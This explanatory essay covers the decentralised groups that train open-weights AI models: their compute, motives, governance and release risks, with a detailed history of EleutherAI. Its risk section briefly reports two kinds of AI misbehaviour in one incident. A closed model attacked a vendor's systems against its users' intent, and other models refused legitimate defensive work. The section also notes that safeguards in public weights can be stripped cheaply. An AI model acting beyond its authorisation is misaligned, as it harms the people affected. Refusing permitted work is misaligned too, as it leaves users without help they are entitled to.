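# Decentralised consortia that train open-weights AI models: motives, methods and results

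## Open models, training runs and the groups that train them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training one takes an enormous amount of text and many specialised chips running together for weeks or months, so most well-known models come from companies. Some companies keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish *open-weights models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, had downloadable weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

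Since 2020, volunteers, universities, public research bodies and charities have trained open-weights models too, usually by pooling people, data, money and computers because none had enough alone. A coalition of companies joined them in 2026. *Consortium* here refers to any of these groups, though some have no legal form and others are a single laboratory that relies on donations.

### Weights, pretraining and post-training

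A model has an architecture, which is the plan of its network (how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect), and parameters, the billions of numbers that fill in the plan. These numbers are commonly called *weights*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as "learned parameters that overlay the model architecture" to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Anyone with the trained weights, a short program that runs the architecture and a large enough computer can use the model.

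Training has two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model reads a huge body of text, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each point it predicts the next token, and the training software then adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, since its training text also includes lists of questions.

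*Post-training* turns a base model into one that follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) uses the term for everything done to a model after its initial training to predict text. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning may follow. The model attempts tasks, and a score for each attempt guides the changes to its weights.

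Post-training can use far fewer tokens than pretraining. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion, a little over one per cent as many. Even so, the International AI Safety Report finds that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A group that pretrains well can therefore still end up with a model that few people want to use. Feuer says open groups are weaker at post-training because little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public and the open software for it is immature.

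### Open weights and full openness

A person who downloads a model's weights can run the model, copy it, examine its internals and train it further for a new purpose. The weights do not include the text the model learned from or the training procedure.

Researchers need the training text to check whether a model's test scores are inflated by test material it saw in training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) searched the model's training text for passages that also appeared in its tests. They found that a bug had caused their filter to miss long documents such as books, and that the training text contained almost all of the material in several tests. They left those tests out of their results. An outsider with only the weights could have suspected the problem but could not have run that search.

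A *fully open model* is an open-weights model released with its training data or data recipe, its training code and usually its intermediate *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The Open Source Initiative's similar definition of open-source AI requires the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A full description of the data is enough where developers cannot lawfully or practically share it. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, sets a stricter standard in *More than open*, which holds that nobody can study a model scientifically without access to the pretraining data itself. The GPT-3 episode supports the stricter standard, at least for scientific study, because a description may be enough to rebuild something similar but will not reveal whether a particular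 test question was in the text.

Some groups publish still more. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, also releases its experiments, training settings and logs (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*).

Full openness is rare among well-known models. In August 2026, Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for. Such a sample leans towards large companies, and Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Still, in ordinary use, "open-source AI" nearly always means open weights and little else.

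### How much computing a training run takes

The computing work in a training run, or *compute*, is counted in *FLOPs*, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate for pretraining:

**compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The figure of six operations per parameter per token goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), and Brown and colleagues explain how it is derived. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which takes two calculations, each about as large as the prediction, and so adds four operations. The estimate omits attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than a tenth of the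 compute in the models Brown and colleagues analysed.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs

The A100 is a data-centre chip (GPU) that NVIDIA introduced in 2020. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports about 140 trillion useful operations a second on each A100, and estimates that 1,024 of them would take 34 days to train a model of GPT-3's size. A single A100 would take about 95 years. The paper's method repeats part of the calculation to save memory, so it uses eight operations where the rule has six. With six, one chip would need about 71 years. A chip ten times as fast would still need seven to ten years.

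The hobbyist's second difficulty is memory. In the same tests, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters took up 13.8 terabytes. In proportion, a checkpoint of GPT-3 would take up about 2.4 terabytes. An A100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take about thirty of them to hold the training run. Software can move the excess to disk, but this makes training much slower.

A company with a large cluster has neither problem. The system in *MegaScale* (2024) needed 1.75 days on 12,288 GPUs to train a model of the same size on the same number of tokens. But even at OpenAI in 2020, when Brown and colleagues found the bug in their filter, they judged it too expensive to retrain GPT-3 on corrected data.

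Even small models can now take more compute to train than GPT-3 did. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that this took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than five times as much as GPT-3.

The word "active" in the rule matters for *mixture-of-experts models*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Marin's newest model is called 535B-A23B because it has 535 billion parameters in total and 23 billion active ones. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. The rule gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, eight times the figure for GPT-3. Using the total parameter count instead would overstate the compute 23-fold. The machines still need enough memory to store all 535 billion parameters.

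Each of these figures covers one successful pretraining run and excludes experiments, failed attempts and post-training, which can take a lot of compute. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that before the 535B model, the Marin team used about 10²³ FLOPs to train a model with 129 billion parameters. That is nearly a third of GPT-3's compute.

### Two senses of "decentralised"

"Decentralised" can mean that several parties share *control* of an AI project, deciding together what to train and how, or that the project's *hardware* is spread across many places. A project can have either feature without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because a group of strangers on the internet seems to have both.

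EleutherAI, a volunteer collective formed in July 2020 to make a public counterpart to GPT-3, had decentralised control but not decentralised hardware. It had no formal membership, and anyone could join its chat server and start a project, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). But the chips were in the data centres of donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave. Marin is closer to the opposite. Its engineers wrote a scheduler that lets them use computers anywhere in the world, Hall reports, but a single lab decides what those computers do.

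Covenant-72B is harder to classify. It was trained on scattered hardware, and entry was *permissionless*, meaning that anyone who met the technical rules, which included having at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, could join and leave freely. But Lidin and colleagues chose the architecture and data and changed the training settings during the run, while a validator, a program that scores contributions, selected whose work counted in each round. Participants could influence the run mainly by leaving, since the organisers had to extend the schedule when fewer took part than it assumed.

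There was also a dispute over control of Bittensor, the blockchain network on which the run took place. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left the network and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over a system he presented as decentralised, The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. Steeves denied suspending payments of the network's crypto token but did not address the wider charge, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The accusation is one side's account of a business dispute and does not settle who controls Bittensor, but it makes it unsafe to assume that control is shared because anyone can join.

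### Five kinds of group

The groups differ most in where their chips come from and in who makes the technical decisions.

| Kind of group | Who supplies the compute | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer collective | Donors, mainly cloud companies and research programmes | The members who start and join each project | EleutherAI |
| Public consortium | Publicly funded supercomputing centres | Researchers from the participating institutions | BigScience |
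| Open lab with staff | Foundations and companies, through gifts | The lab's employees, working in public view | Marin |
| Permissionless network | Anyone with suitable hardware, for pay in crypto tokens | The organising team; a validator selects contributions | Covenant-72B |
| Company coalition | One member company | The companies that build the base model, with advice and data from the rest | Nemotron Coalition |

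The last row is based on an announcement by NVIDIA (2026) that lists eight partner companies. Mistral AI and NVIDIA build the first base model on NVIDIA's cloud, and the members contribute data, tests and expertise. The coalition clearly shares work, but the announcement contains no voting rule, so it is uncertain how far the coalition shares control.

The third column does not show the influence of whoever supplies the compute. One study by BigScience, an international research collaboration that trained on a French public supercomputer, is titled *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). When the grant is fixed, the compute rule gives the combinations of model size and training text that fit within it. At the 140 trillion operations a second given above for the A100, a million GPU-hours come to about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is enough to train a model of GPT-3's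 size on some 480 billion tokens, or one half as large on twice as much text. The researchers can choose between those two, but the grant rules out anything much bigger.

### What regular releases would require

New releases quickly make a model outdated. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weights models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. For anyone who wants to rely on a group's models, the number of months between major releases (the *cadence*) therefore matters about as much as the quality of any single model.

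A group can train a single model with one supply of chips and a team that stays together until the model is done. Releasing models steadily takes more, because the work on successive models has to overlap. On 29 October 2026, for example, Marin released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters that had just finished post-training, while its 535B model was still in its last week of pretraining. To keep up this pace, a group must secure the compute, staff, data and money for the next run before the current one ends.

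Compute is the most visible of these needs. The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the chips for Marin's 535B run, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, the non-profit that houses Marin. The gift covers one run, so Marin still has to find compute for the next.

Staff are easier to overlook. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept an earlier Marin run, for a 32-billion-parameter model, going on most days, so a single run does not need many people. But someone who is looking after a run cannot also prepare the next one, and by September 2026 Marin had ten full-time employees, up from one a year earlier. Volunteers are harder to plan around. Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI members who were keen at the start often drifted away or delivered late.

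A group can reuse much of its pretraining text from one model to the next. Post-training data is scarcer, and Feuer notes that other new labs get around the shortage by buying private datasets, which costs money and is hard to reconcile with a promise to publish everything. A group also has to pay its staff in the months when it has no training run to show a donor. Kari Briski of NVIDIA, explaining the Nemotron Coalition to the press, called a frontier model an investment that "most organizations can’t make alone" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Her company sells the chips, but the arithmetic above supports her claim, and releasing models regularly means making that investment again each time.

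## Why groups outside the large labs train open models

Anyone can copy an open-weights model, so a group that trains one can seldom recover the cost by selling it. Those who supply the money, computers and labour must therefore have other motives, which fall roughly into four kinds. Each kind calls for a different sort of release.

| Motive | What the group wants | What it has to release |
|---|---|---|
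| Research | To find out how models learn and why they behave as they do | Data, code and checkpoints; the model can be small and weak |
| Supply | A good model that no company or government can take away | Strong weights on simple licence terms, then successors |
| Commercial | Demand for something else, such as chips, cloud services or a crypto token | Weights that attract users or attention; the data can stay private |
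| Political | Less dependence on a few companies or a foreign country, or influence abroad | Weights good enough to replace the ones people use now |

Most groups have more than one motive. A group's releases are usually better evidence of its motives than its public statements, because they show how it chose to use its limited compute.

### Studying how models learn

OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the model's weights. In a statement to the US Senate, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI recalled that the group's founders thought this held back research into what such models can do, where they fail and how biased they are. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, told VentureBeat that the most useful thing the group could do was to give academics access to such models, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

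EleutherAI's early releases were only partly useful for research. In 2021 and early 2022 it released GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, each for a time the largest model of its kind that the public could download. Outsiders could examine these models, but they were poorly suited to controlled comparisons because they had been trained on slightly different text in different orders, and the team had saved checkpoints inconsistently. EleutherAI's own researchers pointed this out in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023). They had looked for a family of public models that met the needs of research and found none, so they trained one.

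Pythia consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. It trained every model on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, using the same text in the same order for all eight models in each set. The team saved each model's weights before training, at ten early steps (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) and after every thousandth step, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. It also published a tool that reconstructs the text used at each step, so researchers can tell exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

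The Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order and differ in little besides size, so researchers can use them to study the effect of size. Finished weights cannot replace such a suite. If a large model from one company recites passages from its training text more often than a small model from another, the cause could be the size, the text or one of many training settings. Pythia's checkpoints also show when a behaviour appeared, and a researcher can go back to an earlier checkpoint, change one thing and train again.

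To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the run, for four of the models. They used the same text but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, then compared the results with the original models. On WinoBias, which tests how often a model picks the stereotyped pronoun in sentences about occupations, stereotyping fell at all four sizes. The largest of the four, with 6.9 billion parameters, now picked the anti-stereotyped pronoun more often. Scores on another test, CrowS-Pairs, also fell, but they fluctuated so much during training that the team could not tell whether the model or the test was unstable. Repeating 7% of a run takes only 7% of its compute, which makes such experiments feasible for a university.

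Biderman and colleagues also tested whether a model remembers text it reads late in training better than text it reads early, as several researchers had assumed. They gave models the first 32 tokens of passages from the training text and checked whether the models continued with exactly the next 32. The memorised passages were spread evenly over the training run, so a developer cannot stop a model from memorising private text by placing it at the start. The team still suggests placing it there, because developers can then detect the memorisation in an early checkpoint, while there is time to act.

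Researchers can also use the record of what data each model was trained on, and when, to connect the model's answers to that data. The team counted how often particular numbers and names had appeared up to a given checkpoint, and compared the counts with the model's accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with frequency after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models showed almost no correlation. This method can explain why a model does well on some subjects and badly on others, but it does not identify the passage behind a particular answer.

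The design of the Pythia suite fits the stated motive. The team put consistency ahead of performance and used one architecture throughout, although other researchers thought it harmed small models. Pythia still performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size. A result from a single training run may be an accident of the random starting weights, so *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, for a total of ten at each of five sizes. With some exceptions, the results were stable across runs.

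Researchers still use Pythia. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, a study from October 2026, includes two of its models. But the suite is dated. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) points out that Pythia's largest model scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Researchers can't use Pythia to study how an ability develops if none of its models has that ability.

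Olmicro, Ai2's successor to Pythia, consists of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. The models can take in up to 64,000 tokens. Ai2 says researchers had asked for small models that they could study on modest hardware. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, so a university group could repeat the run with a change of its own. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. By the compute rule, it used about 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly four times the compute of Pythia's largest model, though it has less than a quarter of the parameters. Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models, which predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. A researcher can therefore test a change on the small models with some hope that the result will carry over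 to a larger one.

Pythia is better suited to comparisons between sizes, however, because all of its models were trained on the same amount of text. Ai2 pretrained the smallest Olmicro model on 423 billion tokens and the largest on 5.07 trillion, so differences between the finished models may come from their size or from the twelvefold difference in pretraining tokens. Researchers can compare checkpoints at equal token counts instead, but at 423 billion tokens the largest model had completed only a twelfth of its pretraining.

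Ai2's larger Olmo models serve the same purpose for questions that tiny models cannot answer. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares two Ai2 models with 7 billion parameters and different architectures at 30 matching points in training. The newer design predicted text better, especially on a certain subset of tokens. The study chose that subset using only the final checkpoints, but the pattern held at all 30 points. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses the versions that Ai2 saved after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see which stage changed a model's behaviour. Neither kind of study is possible when a company publishes only its finished chatbot.

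Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Ai2, told Turing Post in February 2026 that open models would drive the next ten years of AI research, though he did not expect them to catch up with closed ones. He had a vested interest in the claim, but the studies above support a modest version of it. A group with this motive can count a weak model as a success if its training history is complete.

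### Securing a supply of models

EleutherAI's other early motive was to obtain things it could not get elsewhere. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text either, so the members were "forced to do it ourselves", as EleutherAI put it in an account of its first year, and compiled the Pile. A group that trains models because companies withhold them has less reason to continue once companies release them. EleutherAI explains in its own history that it turned from releasing models towards studying them as the public gained access to more models from others.

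By 2026 many users had a different worry, that the companies releasing good weights might stop. Most of those companies are Chinese. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on American firms that use Chinese open-weights models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one model that is built into a larger system could take six months.

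Neither company has paid the developers, which suits the users, but a supplier without income may change its terms. The chairmen write that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Chinese officials have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits.

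A developer cannot delete weights that a user has already downloaded, so Airbnb's assistant would keep working. But users would not get the next version, and theirs would soon be outdated. Hsu therefore wants America and its allies to release open models "on a dependable schedule", so that anyone who builds on one can count on a successor.

American policy also threatens this supply. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the Trump administration had already considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Some buyers avoid Chinese models even without a ban.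 In 2025, Lambert wrote in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that people vastly underestimated how many companies cannot use models from Qwen or DeepSeek.

American companies can change their terms as well. Amazon released an open-weights model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 under a licence that claims a share of some users' revenue. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), co-host Florian Brand said such licences were becoming more common and felt like "two steps backwards" from the simple terms that spread in 2025.

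This makes a good case for suppliers whose income does not depend on licences, but a consortium is not necessarily dependable, since donors can lose interest as easily as companies can change their licences. The real advantage belongs to groups that publish everything, including their data and code. Another group could continue from Marin's or Ai2's work if it found the compute, but nobody outside Alibaba could do the same with Qwen if the company stopped releasing models.

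Too few models serve speakers of small languages, and more English models will not fix that. Biderman and colleagues considered training Pythia on many languages but decided against it because they could not judge the quality of the available text, some of which others had found dubious, and had no tests as thorough as the English ones. Speakers of a language are better able to judge both the text and the tests. This is one reason countries such as Switzerland pay for their own models, even though they could download a stronger one from China.

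### Commercial and political motives

Lambert doubts that many companies have a financial reason to release open models. He wrote in *What comes next with open models*, in spring 2026, that most did so out of hope, principle or generosity. NVIDIA is the clearest exception, because people who train or run an open model need chips, which it sells. Lambert asked one of its vice-presidents why the company builds such models, and part of the answer, which he repeated to Turing Post, was that "NVIDIA is going to sell more GPUs".

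The commercial motive on a blockchain network is less direct. People who contributed computing to Covenant-72B earned Bittensor's crypto token, and anyone who holds the token stands to gain if a model draws attention to the network, whether or not people use the model. The organisers therefore have a reason to stress what makes the run unusual, such as its size and scattered hardware. This does not make the training results false, but the number of users is better evidence of the model's value than the attention it received.

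For Chinese companies, commercial and political motives are hard to separate. The House chairmen describe open releases as a deliberate state strategy, and cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The companies told Lambert that wealthy American customers will not send their data to a service in China, and that downloadable weights are therefore the only way to reach them. Both accounts can be true, because a company may release weights to win customers and the government may support it because those customers are abroad.

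EleutherAI has a different political motive. Its mission statement says that the employees of a few companies should not be the only people who decide the future of the technology. The chairmen's aim is national. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement of their report, presents the problem as a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. An open model from a large American company would solve that problem but do little to address EleutherAI's concern about who decides the technology's future.

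Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) brought these interests together. It urges policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to prevent an American ban or limit on such models.

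Twenty-five companies and groups signed the letter at the start, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google joined over the same weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison counted 235 companies by 2 August, including Amazon. The longer list on Microsoft's copy also includes EleutherAI, Marin's parent Open Athena, and two companies that train models over the internet, Prime Intellect and Nous Research. DoorDash also signed, but Anthropic did not.

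The letter supports open weights in general but does not commit anyone to releasing a model, let alone the training data, so OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping most of their models closed. Amazon signed and then attached revenue terms to Ergo. Ai2, which publishes more than almost any signatory, is not on the list. That same week, Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate about open models and was hiding its real difficulties.

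Small open groups did have a stake in the letter's passage on distillation, the practice of using one model's outputs to train another. A broad restriction would most hurt groups that cannot afford to buy private datasets. Lambert told Turing Post that once closed models are good at a task, they make it easier to create training data for it. The White House had just accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale theft from American companies, and the signatories asked policymakers to pursue unlawful copying without restricting distillation itself.

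### The risk of releasing weights

Nobody can recall an open-weights model, which makes it both reliable for users and risky. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, block an abusive customer or withdraw the model, but a developer has no such control over copies of published weights. The signatories of the July letter concede that, once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control". The House chairmen write that anyone can remove the safeguards trained into a public model for a few thousand dollars in compute. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that nearly all the safety measures proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors do not have the weights.

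EleutherAI defended building and releasing large models in a mid-2021 blog post by Leahy, as InfoQ (2021) reported. It argued that some important safety research needs direct access to a large model, and that models of GPT-3's size were safe enough to release because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. It also claimed that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. If volunteers with donated computers could build one, so could any well-funded actor. On disinformation, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that society had learned to live with faked images without banning the software, and that hiding language models would only delay the search for real defences.

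Two of these arguments conflict. EleutherAI wanted to release a model because researchers with little money could not train their own, but a release would also help criminals who could not afford to train one. The post responds by assuming that the most dangerous 1% of actors cause more than 99% of the harm and can obtain the technology anyway. That may be true of a state that spreads propaganda, but it is less convincing for crimes that a small group can commit with a downloaded model and a rented computer.

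EleutherAI also ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. A year later, Phang and colleagues acknowledged that doing research in public can also spread harmful knowledge, and that EleutherAI could not vet every discussion on its open chat server as carefully as its major releases. EleutherAI now takes the objection more seriously than it did in its 2021 post, and its staff are developing safeguards for open-weights models that are meant to survive further training by people who download the models.

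In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Commentators warned of the dangers if an open model reached the same level. Lambert (2026) objected in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that restricting open models could weaken cybersecurity further. According to the House chairmen, an American AI developer found within five months that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.

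That autumn Lambert wrote that the world would have been "fine" if Mythos itself had been released with open weights in April. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed, and on 30 October he reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He kept most of his position. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which he thought had matched Mythos, had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but an attacker would still have to lure victims there. Lambert expected companies to adopt open models for defence faster than most attackers would adopt them for attack. But he withdrew the word "fine" as a description of what was coming, credited some of the safety researchers he had criticised,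 and admitted that he was nervous and no expert on cybersecurity.

A month without a disaster is weak evidence, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims may not notice a theft for months. The facts are also disputed. On 14 November Lambert wrote that no popular Chinese open-weights model had yet driven a major hack, though he thought one eventually would. Six days later the House chairmen described break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. They cited public reports that the attacker had used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, Lambert either overlooked the case or did not think the model contributed enough to count.

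There is also evidence that open models help defenders. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes an incident in July 2026 in which a closed model attacked a vendor's systems, which its users had not intended. Other closed models refused to help with the defence because their safeguards treated the work as dangerous, so an open model was used instead. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models were already so close to the best closed ones that withholding a model no longer kept its abilities from attackers.

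For most of these groups, the risk of releasing a model depends on what others have already released. Pythia and Olmicro add almost nothing to an attacker's options, since much stronger models are free to download. The same is probably true of a larger model such as Marin's 535B, as long as it trails the best Chinese releases. This defence weakens as a group catches up with the strongest models. When EleutherAI argued in 2021 that a model of GPT-3's size was safe to release, GPT-3 had been out for a year. A group that comes within four months of the best closed models has only four months of such experience to draw on.

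## Volunteers and lent cloud computers: EleutherAI

On 3 July 2020 Connor Leahy posted a link to a paper about training very large models in a chat room for machine-learning enthusiasts, and suggested giving OpenAI "a run for their money". According to EleutherAI's *FAQ*, he was half joking, but Leo Gao took the idea seriously. That month they and Sid Black opened their own server on Discord, a chat service, and set out to build a public copy of GPT-3. Phang and colleagues recall that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, and all worked unpaid.

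The group had no money for chips, but Leahy had some chips on loan from Google. While trying to copy GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, he had gained access to a Google programme that lends researchers TPUs, its own AI chips, for free. The group joked in its FAQ that its plan for getting more was to ask "please, sir, may I have some more?" Google could take the chips back at short notice.

Members also considered pooling graphics cards over the internet, but by October 2020 they had decided against it. They doubted that the calculations behind each update, which involve every weight and are easily disrupted, would work on such a network. They did not expect to find enough contributors to exceed the compute Google was already lending them, and they knew of no efficient way to stop a malicious participant from spoiling the run. The project therefore began on Google's chips, although it aimed to loosen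 large companies' hold on AI.

### How volunteers shared the work

EleutherAI had a flat structure, but each project had a leader and a few core contributors. A member with an idea usually tried it out alone, then recruited helpers in the open chat, and could ask for a share of the group's chips once the plan was clear. Phang and colleagues write that nearly all discussion was in writing and visible to everybody, so a newcomer in another time zone could read it later and join in.

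Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored when he found the server through a Reddit post. He spent the next month collecting and cleaning text, and was the fourth of twelve authors on the paper about the resulting dataset. Later he added features to the demonstration website for GPT-J and helped test GPT-NeoX-20B.

The biggest project had more of a hierarchy. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) names Black as lead developer and Stella Biderman as lead scientist and project manager. The paper has seventeen authors, but Black worked on five of the ten tasks in its list of contributions, and he alone programmed the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Many people helped because anyone could join, but the main model still depended on a few people whom the group could not easily replace.

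### The Pile

The group's first major release was the Pile, a collection of training text published on 1 January 2021. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB (886 gigabytes) of mostly English text from 22 datasets, 14 of them new. The largest are filtered web pages (227 GiB), books (101 GiB from one collection alone), computer code from GitHub (95 GiB) and medical papers (90 GiB). The rest includes patents, court opinions, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

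The Pile repeats the sources that EleutherAI's volunteers thought best, so a model trains on Wikipedia, for example, three times in one pass through the collection. With these repeats, a full pass comes to 1,254 GiB. At the paper's average of 0.293 tokens per byte, that is about 395 billion tokens, more than the 300 billion that GPT-3 was trained on. The volunteers therefore had enough text for their target model before they had the chips to train it.

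To test the mixture, Gao and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile and on two collections of ordinary web text. The model trained on the Pile was better at predicting text from each of the Pile's sources. It had an advantage there because it had trained on similar text, but it also did better on separate language tests.

Building a dataset suited a group with many volunteers but little hardware, since most of the work was finding, converting and filtering text. The dataset was also immediately useful to others. According to CoreWeave (2022), the developers who trained on the Pile included Anthropic, the Israeli company AI21, and Microsoft together with NVIDIA.

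About 12% of the weighted mixture came from Books3, an obvious copyright risk because it consisted of published books copied from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. The group wanted books because a model trained on them learns to keep track of a long text.

### What came out

EleutherAI released its main language models over eleven months:

| Model | Weights public | Parameters | Chips | Compute, as a share of GPT-3's | Standing at release |
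|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google's TPUs | 1% and 2% | Larger version was the largest public model of its kind |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google's TPUs | 5% | Largest of its kind; close to the GPT-3 version of similar size |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | 96 A100s from CoreWeave | 15–18% | Largest of its kind; clearly behind the full GPT-3 |

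"Of its kind" means English-language models that generate text from left to right. Phang and colleagues leave out one earlier model with 11 billion parameters, Megatron-11B, because it performed worse than much smaller models.

The team thought of the GPT-Neo models as practice. EleutherAI admitted in a retrospective on its first year that it trained the models with an awkward Google software library and then left them on its hard drives for months. When it finally published the weights, people downloaded them more than 100,000 times, although the members had not expected much interest in models that small.

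GPT-J was a side project too. While the group waited for hardware for a bigger model, Ben Wang wrote a simpler program for training medium-sized models on the spare TPUs. InfoQ reported that the run covered 402 billion tokens and took about five weeks. Import AI's *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021) raised the question of who at Google was providing the compute and what they thought of the project. Wang's team thanked Google's research programme for the chips, and another Google team for early access to a new way of using them.

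*GPT-J 6B*, the technical description published with EleutherAI's model, compares the model with the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The two scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other on four standard tests. The GPT-3 scores came from OpenAI's own tests, which may have used slightly different questions and settings, and both models may have seen some test material in training. The comparison still supports the claim that volunteers could match OpenAI's work at this size a year after OpenAI had published it.

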